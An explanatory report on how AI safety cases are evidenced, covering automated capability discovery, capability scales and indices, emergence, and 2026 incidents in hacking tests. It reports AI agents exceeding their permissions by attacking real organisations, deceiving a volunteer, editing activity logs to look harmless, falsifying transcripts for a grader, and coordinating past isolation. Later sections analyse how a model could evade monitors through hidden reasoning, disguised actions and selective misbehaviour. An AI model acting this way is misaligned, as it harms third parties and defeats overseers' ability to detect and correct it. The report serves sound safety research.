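Testers can retrain a model on a dangerous task only if they have thought of the task. Better prompts, larger budgets and planted abilities have the same limitation, because they all start from a named ability. A safety case may therefore be accurate about every ability it lists but omit a dangerous one. This is most likely when a developer describes a model narrowly, for example as a coding assistant, but the model is also good at many other things.

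Evaluators can search more widely by having another model invent the tests, by rating tasks on the abilities they require so that results carry over to new tasks, or by combining many benchmarks into a single index.

### One model invents the tests

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model as a "scientist" and another as its "subject". The scientist looks at a sample of the tasks it has found so far and writes a new one in code, with instructions and a way to mark the answer. It checks the code for errors and adjusts the difficulty according to how well the subject does. It then compares the task with the most similar ones in the collection and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each surviving task several times. A program marks tasks that have one right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest.

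In the main experiment, GPT-4o both invented the tasks and attempted them. Over 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks, at a cost of about ten cents each. Software sorted them into 25 clusters, such as puzzles, code, legal texts and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that Lu and colleagues could not find online, but it failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

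Human judges considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Measured against human marks, the automated marks had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of automated passes that people also passed with the share of human passes that the program also passed, so 0.86 does not mean 86% agreement. The automated marking was slightly too generous, which is the safer error here because a false alarm only leads to a second look. But agreement fell on the tasks people rated very difficult, where an unexpected ability would matter most.

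When the search stopped, about 20% of proposals were still new, compared with 27% over the whole run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the search produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, many of them more abstract or mixing several fields. GPT-4o's abilities were the same in both searches, so the number of tasks found depends heavily on the scientist. Lu and colleagues also found that repeated runs with GPT-4o ended with similar collections. A developer could mistake that consistency for completeness, when it may only mean that the same scientist keeps proposing similar tasks.

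These experiments covered only written tasks that the subject answered in a single turn. A hacking agent uses tools over many turns, so this version of the search would miss much of what it can do. The subject also had little help beyond a prompt to reason step by step, so the elicitation gap could be large on every task. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement existing safety tests.

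### Profiles that carry over to new tasks

To predict how the model will do on a task outside the list of 1,330, a developer needs to know what each task demands. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) rates tasks on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, so about one in a thousand can answer a level 4 question.

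GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, and its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions rated no higher on any other scale. Ability depends much less on the choice of questions than an ordinary score does. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the test had contained many more of the hardest questions, the score would have dropped below 40%, but the ability would still have been 4.3.

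Suppose the hacking developer's model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in computing knowledge. A simple way to predict its success on a task is to subtract each of the task's demands from the matching ability and apply the S-shaped curve σ to the smaller margin. A margin of zero gives a 50% chance of success, as the definition of ability requires.

| Exercise | Reasoning needed | Knowledge needed | Smaller margin | Predicted success |
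|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| B, with manuals that raise the model's knowledge to 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 73% |

The model reasons well enough for exercise B and fails only because it lacks knowledge. A developer who recorded only the failure might assume in the safety case that the model can't do the exercise, but the profile shows that any user could remove this limit by giving the model the right manuals.

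For their real predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on each AI model's past results, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They report AUROC, which is the chance that the prediction was higher for a randomly chosen question the AI model got right than for a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

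| AI model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports accuracy of about 88% on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure should not be compared with those in the table, which use a different measure.

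The predictions are useful, and on new benchmarks they beat a language model fine-tuned for the same purpose, which scored 0.69. But they were much less reliable on new benchmarks for o1, the most capable model tested. Zhou and colleagues think predictions were weaker on unfamiliar material probably mainly because their questions covered too few of the possible combinations of demands. They also say they had too few very hard questions, since o1 still succeeded fairly often at the top of the scales. A developer with a new frontier model would face the same problems, or worse ones.

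The ratings also show that none of the 20 benchmarks both covered a good range of the abilities its makers named and avoided demanding others. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but the questions varied in difficulty mostly by how much knowledge of applied and social science they required. A model could fail such a test because it lacked that knowledge, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it could not reason.

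Profiles can show that a model is more general than its description suggests. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at working out what other people believe and want. The evidence for this second ability is limited, because only about 300 questions tested it. A developer who thought of such a model as a mathematics specialist would have had no reason to test for that ability.

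Even so, a profile covers only the scales somebody thought to include. For example, none of the 18 scales measures stealth, which DeepMind's inability argument depended on. Zhou and colleagues expect to add scales over time, including for systems that do more than read and write text.

### One number for general capability

A capability index instead reduces everything to one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version. The basic idea is to apply Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' formula for capabilities to whole benchmarks. A model with capability *C* has an expected score of roughly σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* again sets how steep the curve is. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

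This lets analysts compare models that have no useful test in common. Suppose *a* is 1 and a model scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one. The new benchmark is then two units harder. If a later model scores 73% on the new benchmark, it is two units more capable than the first model. Its expected score on the old benchmark would be 95%, which would hardly distinguish it from competing models.

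The values of an index of this kind depend on which models and benchmarks it includes, so adding new ones can change the estimates for old ones. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales to avoid this problem. An index also hides differences between subjects, so Epoch AI built a separate one from about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

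Developers also use an index to watch for changes in the pace of progress. According to *Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, progress on the index had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on when the analyst assumed the speed-up began. Anthropic later set its threshold for automated AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI. The lowest estimate is just under a doubling and the highest is more than twice that, so the choice of starting point could determine whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold. The index also cannot show whether AI caused the speed-up. Anthropic attributed it to human research and concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold.

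### Model 2

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as calling it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. But it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, a lead that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates to about a month of progress.

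CoBench, a more specific test, gave a different result. It measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic uses it to judge how close a model is to substituting for its researchers, and thinks a model that could do so fully would score about 85%. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the released model Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

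An average can hide an improvement like this. If an index gave equal weight to 20 benchmarks, a gain of 20 points on one of them would raise the average by only one point. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the usual range of general skills. If so, the index may accurately measure Model 2's general ability but still be a poor guide to how much the model could speed up AI research.

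Anthropic left out of CoBench the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which lowers that model's score and probably the scores of models with similar strengths. Mythos 5 also did worse than the older Mythos Preview, so differences of a few points may mean little, though a lead of 12.5 points is harder to dismiss. If Anthropic's next models improved by the same amount, measured by the odds of success, they would need between two and three such steps to reach 85%.

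A developer who relied on the index alone would have reported steady progress. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had cited both the expected trend and the gap between the model and its human engineers. For Model 2, the company said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in ability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were already too easy in February, and that the company had based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

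### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Developers have more need for wide searches if new abilities can appear suddenly. In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some do. On certain tasks, small models did no better than chance, while larger ones did much better. The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size.

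In Zhou and colleagues' example of a longer test, an exercise contains ten simple sums and the model gets credit only when all ten are right. This makes the exercise much harder than any single sum in it. If the errors are independent, they compound as in the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that gets each sum right with probability *p* passes with probability *p*^10.

| Chance of getting one sum right | Chance of getting all ten right |
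|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the ability appeared suddenly between the second and fourth models. A tester who gave the first model 100 attempts would probably see no successes and might report that the model could not do the task.

Better scoring does not remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, even with smoother scores, models did no better than chance until they became good enough at predicting text in general. A jump may also occur when a model learns a method that works much better than its old one. Jumps can therefore be an effect of the scoring on some tasks and a real change in ability on others.

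The dispute matters for early warning because a smooth measure gives a developer time to prepare. If the developer in the hacking example records how often its model completes each step of an attack, it can see the steps improving while the score for the whole attack is still zero. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore encouraging about early warning, but less so about the harm itself, because an attacker usually needs every step to work. Between the second and fourth models in the table, the attacker's chance of success rises from 3% to 90%, regardless of which measure the developer plots.

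Partial credit also helps only with abilities the developer has thought to break into steps. For other abilities, the developer could keep the tasks from an automated search and rerun them on each new model. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-4o's tasks to the weaker Llama 3 8B. Their method classifies a task as an ability if the tested model consistently solves it and as a failure if the model consistently fails. For early warning, the most useful tasks may be those that the last model never solved and the new one solves occasionally.

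Behaviour could also change suddenly when ability does not. Anthropic's August report raises the concern that both abilities and tendencies might shift abruptly as models grow. Mowshowitz thinks this is likely, because a model that understood the risks of being caught might avoid a harmful strategy until it expected the strategy to succeed. Its ability could have grown steadily before anyone saw it used. No scoring rule would reveal that hidden growth, but directly testing for the ability might if the model cooperated.

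### What a failed search leaves open

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes that readers of a safety test ask, as biochemists do of an experiment, what it measured and which claims that supports. In one of her examples, a model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone work out why an experiment failed. A model that does badly at finding the planted errors may also still be useful in the laboratory.

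Suppose a scientist model proposes 1,330 tasks in an automated search, and none reveals a dangerous ability. If those tasks are treated as a random sample of what the model would propose, the 3/*n* rule lets the developer be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.23% of such tasks would reveal one. This bound doesn't apply to the tasks attackers will choose, which will be very different. A scientist model whose training discourages harmful content may never propose them.

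A scientist can find things it did not already know. Lu and colleagues note that GPT-4o uncovered weaknesses in Llama 3 8B, which was released after GPT-4o's training data ended. But GPT-4o was the stronger model. It is less clear how well a scientist would do with a subject that can do things the scientist cannot, because the scientist might not think of the right task or recognise a correct answer.

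Developers could estimate how much a search misses by planting abilities in a model, as in the sandbagging experiments. They could train the model in unusual skills, such as using an invented language, and count how many the scientist finds without being told what they are. If it found 18 out of 20, the miss rate would be roughly 10%, though only for the kinds of skill that people can think of planting.

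## What use and incidents reveal after testing

Evaluators can plant only the kinds of skill they think of. Once a model is in use, it faces tasks that nobody planned. A developer can therefore support an assumed limit by pointing out that the model has been in use for months and nobody has seen it exceed that limit. The strength of this evidence depends on whether anyone looked and whether exceeding the limit would have left a trace.

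In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic and AISI had deliberately run the models without the filters that customers' versions have. The incidents still matter for any argument that a model is safe because no incidents have been found, since some of these went unnoticed in the testers' own logs for months.

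### What silence is worth

A developer learns of harmful behaviour only if the behaviour leaves a trace, a person or program examines the trace, and that examiner recognises what it shows. Suppose the model of the developer in the hacking example once attacked a real system. If the chances of these three steps are 90%, 5% and 80%, the developer has only a 3.6% chance of hearing about the attack. By the rule that Barrett and colleagues apply to failed tests, hearing nothing then raises the odds that no attack took place by about 4%. If the developer examines every log, the chance of hearing about an attack rises to 72%, and hearing nothing multiplies the odds that none took place by about 3.6.

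The record should also count only the occasions when the model could have shown the behavior in question. A million conversations with a model that has no internet connection provide almost no evidence of what it would do if it had one.

### Anthropic's three searches

Before releasing a model, Anthropic has it attempt capture-the-flag exercises, some built by the testing lab Irregular. Anthropic told the models in these exercises that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, some of the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

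Anthropic started looking for intrusions in its own test runs only after OpenAI disclosed an incident on July 21. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23, covered 141,006 test runs, and had found three intrusions into real organisations' systems by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third. Until that week, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it had never seen a Claude model break into a real company during a test. That statement would have been almost worthless as evidence, because the transcripts showed otherwise and nobody had read them with this question in mind.

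The July search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents to search quickly, and that they missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. It contained a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incomplete search was easier to miss than the failure to search before July, because a reader in early August could reasonably have believed that Anthropic had looked everywhere that mattered.

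Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This result deserves much more weight than the earlier absence of reports, though less than the figure of 481 million transcripts suggests. The 3/*n* rule would put the rate of further incidents below about one in 160 million, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. For this purpose, *n* should count only the transcripts that did, which must be far fewer. The first pass was also suited to finding intrusions over the internet, and would be poor at finding harm inside a company's own network.

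It is also unclear how often the reviewing model detects an intrusion in the logs it reviews. It found all four known cases, but at 95% confidence that result is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. Those four may also have been easier to detect than average, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The company could estimate the rate better by inserting several kinds of invented incidents into the logs and counting how many the model finds.

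### What the transcripts left open

Even after an incident is found, it can be unclear what it shows about the model. In July, Anthropic judged the three intrusions to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had said they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said. Its researchers had gone back to chosen points in the transcripts, edited the evidence the model saw, and rerun the model from there.

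Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. In the unedited replays, it took some action against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A firmer instruction in the prompt cut the rate to zero. A safety case that assumed Opus 4.7 would stop once it knew a target was real would therefore have been wrong, since whether it had permission affected its behaviour much more. Claude Mythos 5, which was responsible for the most serious intrusion, usually carried on even when the edits made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

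The replays also showed that a single good decision in a log is weak evidence that the model would make it again. In July, Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model, an internal research model, stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts.

Pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because the software running the exercise tried to provoke misbehaviour. The models also did serious harm only after concluding,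 correctly, that the setting was in some way fake. Even so, behaviour this common in the new exercise is unlikely to have been very rare under the original conditions, which the audits had not included.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the hacking filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three intrusions it studied in depth. Customers' safety in that case depends on the filters and on what customers ask for, so it does not support a claim that the model is unable to do this.

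### An assumption AISI had not revisited

Unlike Anthropic, whose models were online by accident, UK AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

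UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It had not expected agents to use the connection against real people. It also had not instructed them not to, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. This is another case of an outdated belief, but here the belief was in the testers' own procedures and concerned what models would do as well as what they could do.

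The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. UK AISI noticed it on July 28, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems, and stopped it within about an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the runs as they happened, so an agent whose traffic looked ordinary might have escaped notice. AISI says it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, but it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Until that audit is finished, the lack of earlier sightings is weak evidence that older agents never tried this.

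Agents misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs (21%), but this is not a reliable estimate of the model's general rate of misbehaviour. The runs were not independent, because some agents left instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole cause, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed for a legitimate solution.

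Log reviewers need to know whether models conceal what they have done, and the two Mythos 5 incidents differ on this. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its incident. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged it. A developer who had studied only the first incident might have concluded that this model does not conceal evidence.

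AISI's researchers later ran simulated versions of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 frequently attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5. They also warn that invalid justifications can make monitoring harder. One of Anthropic's offline monitors would probably have missed the most serious of the company's incidents because it accepted the model's account of its actions.

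### Isolation that did not hold at OpenAI

The largest incident was at OpenAI. In July the company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

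The failure of isolation matters for inability arguments as well as for security. A developer who tests agents one at a time may assume that many copies together could do little more than one. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the rest. If deployed agents might be able to communicate, the safety case needs tests of groups or good evidence that the agents will stay isolated.

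The investigation also showed that a transcript can be wrong about what happened. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though all the falsification they saw was on a small scale. The agents were apparently trying to satisfy an automated grader, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. A search of such transcripts for harmful actions could miss some of those actions.

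The investigation is better evidence of what the agents did than of what they did not do, because its data and methods had gaps. It concentrated on July 7 to 13, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the activity leading up to the breach to May. The data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. It was also far too much for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed to a footnote about one such agent, which failed to make clear that an action it described was malicious and deceptive. They also noted that the investigators could not query the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes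 that model as an internal prototype not intended for release, so customer use would not have revealed its behaviour.

### Whether users get the model that was tested

A record of use describes only the version of the model that produced it. Anthropic's fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and UK AISI notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. The released versions may behave differently, so customers' good experience with them is not evidence about the versions tested.

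Two versions of a model can differ in ways that barely show up in tests. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises designed to teach it to respect boundaries and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between past training runs. Anthropic chose that version because staff found it more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. If it had released the version trained with the exercises and later replaced it with the other under the same name, its tests at the time might not have caused any alarm.

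A company can update a model's weights, compress it so that it costs less to run, rewrite its standing instructions or send some requests to a smaller model without changing the name that customers see. The developer can check the weights by computing a digital fingerprint of the file, which almost certainly changes if any number in it changes. Outside evaluators usually see only the answers, so they have to compare them statistically to find out whether two interfaces, such as the developer's own and a cloud provider's, serve the same model.

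A single mismatch between two interfaces does not show that they serve different models, because most models give varying answers to the same prompt. Suppose an evaluator asks each interface the same yes-or-no question 100 times, and one answers yes 70 times and the other 50 times. If both served the same model, a gap at least that large would occur only about four times in 1,000. If the evaluator asked each interface only ten times, and one answered yes seven times and the other five, the gap could easily be due to chance.

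For longer answers, the evaluator can score every pair of answers for similarity. If the models are the same, two answers from different interfaces should on average be as similar as two from the same interface. To see how large a difference chance would produce, the evaluator shuffles the labels showing which interface each answer came from and repeats the calculation many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the evaluator concludes that the interfaces are not equivalent.

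A difference between the models' answers may be harmless, since compression or a change in how randomly the model picks its words can also alter them. Finding no difference does not prove that the models are identical. If an update affects only one prompt in 100, a random sample of 50 prompts will include none of the affected ones about 60% of the time. A comparison based on everyday questions would probably miss an update that improved only the model's hacking, so the evaluator should include prompts from the safety tests. The evaluator also has to repeat the comparison, because the company may change the model the next day.

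Confirming that the deployed model's weights match the tested ones does not check the harness, the software around the model. A new tool or memory feature can invalidate a test result even if the weights stay the same, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. To know whether an old result still applies, an evaluator has to compare the whole system, including its tools, memory, filters and token limits.

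### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI's deployment simulation is meant to predict how a new model will behave in use before it is released. Williams and colleagues had the model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and most of their forecasts of how often behaviors would occur were fairly close to the true rates.

The method works less well for predicting how people will use a model in new ways because it is new. The old conversations contain requests to earlier models, and users tend to give a more capable model harder and longer tasks. The earlier replies in each conversation also came from another model. Anthropic warns of a similar limit in its own replays, in which newer models continued an older model's transcript for a single turn. The newer models mostly behaved better than the older one, but the company says that a proper assessment would have them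 do the whole task themselves.

A simulation's length matters because the intrusions developed slowly. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. In the run Anthropic examined most closely for Opus 4.7, the model took more than 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. A simulation that generates a single reply would show the decisive moment only if it happened to start there. The older conversations would contain such a moment only if an earlier model had already got that far.

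A simulation also reproduces the surroundings its builders believe the model has. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic thought the machines in its hacking exercises had no internet access, so a simulation of those exercises would presumably have left out internet access too. And OpenAI would have learned little about an internal prototype working on hacking exercises from a simulation of ChatGPT traffic, however many conversations it used.

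Some behaviour may therefore appear only in real, monitored work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but saw the most concerning behaviour only in the monitored use that followed. The institute argues for relying more on staged deployment and live monitoring. Anthropic has since installed monitors that stop a test or training run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and reports that they reliably catch behaviour like that in its incidents. The quiet months before July 2026 were not good evidence that no model had got online by mistake, but a month without an alert will now be fairly good evidence if the monitors work as well on new cases.

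## Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities

A month without an alert is good evidence only if a misbehaving model would set off the monitors and couldn't hide what it was doing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states the company's assumption about this in Claim 1 of its eight-claim argument about misalignment: "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

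Anthropic calls a model's processing misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The definition covers reasoning that leaves no visible trace. The argument addresses the risk that a model will deliberately use its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with people's decisions, in a way that makes later catastrophes more likely, such as by altering the results of AI safety research. It excludes honest mistakes. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 as they stood on July 15, 2026.

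Claim 1 is an inability argument about whether a model can deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. Anthropic argues that even if a model wanted to deceive its overseers, it would probably do so badly. The word "strong" allows for a model that can occasionally hide something. The clearest sign of Anthropic's threshold is in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), where the company wrote that earlier models could not hide misaligned goals "reliably across high volume usage, including in high stakes situations".

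### Four weaknesses

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that its models are poor at four things: working something out without writing down the steps (opaque reasoning), keeping their intentions out of the reasoning they do write, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when they are likely to get away with it (acting selectively).

To escape notice by people who check both its reasoning and its actions, a model would need only two of the four skills, one to keep its plan out of what it writes and one to keep its action from attracting attention. A model that could plan internally would have nothing to leave out of its written reasoning, and one that could pick moments when nobody was checking would have less need to disguise what it did. Anthropic can therefore defend Claim 1 by showing that a model lacks both ways of hiding a plan or both ways of hiding an action, but not by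 showing that it lacks just one of the four skills.

The two weaknesses in hiding a plan matter only if people read the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's evidence assumes they do, and asks what happens if nobody does or if the model can infer that nobody does. Anthropic also disclosed that its models' written reasoning was exposed to grading during training. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may teach it to leave out whatever scores badly, which is the skill Anthropic says its models lack.

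The models' weakness at opaque reasoning may be the first to disappear. Upstox reports that Anthropic's researchers had already acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 could do some computation outside its visible reasoning, though they found no evidence that it systematically hid messages in ordinary text. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the month after the August report, could do far more unwritten reasoning than its predecessors. Astra is not an Anthropic model, but it shows that one release can overturn an assumption of this kind.

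It is harder to judge how well models disguise their actions, because investigators know only about the attempts they caught and can't tell how many succeeded. In April, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively disguised what they were doing. Mythos 5 later edited its activity to look harmless during the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

Selective action matters most for the claim about reliability, because a model that rarely misbehaves has fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model hides each harmful action with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows its chance of hiding every harmful action.

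| Chance of hiding one action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that hid 99 out of 100 harmful actions would almost certainly leave traces if it pursued a harmful goal throughout its work, but would probably leave none if it acted on that goal only ten times. Claim 1 is therefore much easier to support for frequent misconduct than for rare misconduct.

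In its April report, Anthropic considered a version of this problem, in which a misaligned model might do nothing harmful, or nothing noticeable, for many months to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because it would have expected less careful models to fail visibly first. That expectation is reasonable if models get better at hiding gradually, but less reasonable if one model is much better at it than the last.

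### What the other claims take from Claim 1

Anthropic divides the risk from naturally arising misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is what it already has reason to expect. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing in situations narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would cause, times the fraction of that harm that isn't prevented.

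Anthropic uses Claims 2 to 6 to argue that enough of these quantities are small. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered the right pathways to harm, and Claim 8 covers misalignment that someone deliberately creates.

| Claim | How it depends on Claim 1 |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Anthropic has seen no evidence of hidden misconduct behind the misconduct it knows about |
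| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Anthropic expects that tests, and the use of earlier models, would have revealed it |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The evidence is similar, but weaker because the behaviour would be rarer |
| 5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need several attempts, and Anthropic would probably catch one |
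| 6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | The misalignment has already escaped notice, so its effects must be easier to detect |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Indirectly, through the arguments about each pathway |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Partly, because the planted behaviour would have to escape detection |

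One limitation Anthropic lists, in section 2.16.1, is that "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". According to Mowshowitz's summary of section 2.21, the company also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that a well-supported and general version of Claim 1 would strengthen many other parts of the argument. But even a model with no covert capabilities would not reassure Mowshowitz much, because it could cause harm in other ways.

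Even modest doubts about Claim 1 make an absence of observed misconduct much less reassuring. Suppose a misaligned model would show observable misconduct 95% of the time if it lacked covert capabilities, but only 10% if it had them. If Anthropic were certain that the model lacked them, seeing no misconduct would raise the odds against misalignment twentyfold. If it thought there was a 10% chance that a misaligned model would have them, the odds would rise about sevenfold, and at 30% only about threefold. These percentages are for misaligned models, which may be more likely than models in general to have covert capabilities if the same training produces both a hidden goal and the skill to hide it.

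Anthropic multiplies the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment by the share of the resulting harm it expects to miss, but both figures depend on Claim 1. If that claim is false, misalignment is more likely to have escaped notice, and Anthropic is also less likely to prevent the harm. For example, a 1% chance of misalignment and a 30% share of harm missed give a product of 0.3%. If stronger covert capabilities raised those figures to 5% and 90%, the product would be 4.5%, which is 15 times as high.

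Mowshowitz also doubts the argument that Anthropic would catch at least one of several attempts. The argument depends on staff recognising dangerous misconduct as different from the minor misconduct they already see and tolerate. Mowshowitz cites the three intrusions that Anthropic had overlooked in its own hacking tests. A model can avoid detection without covert capabilities if nobody is looking for misconduct.

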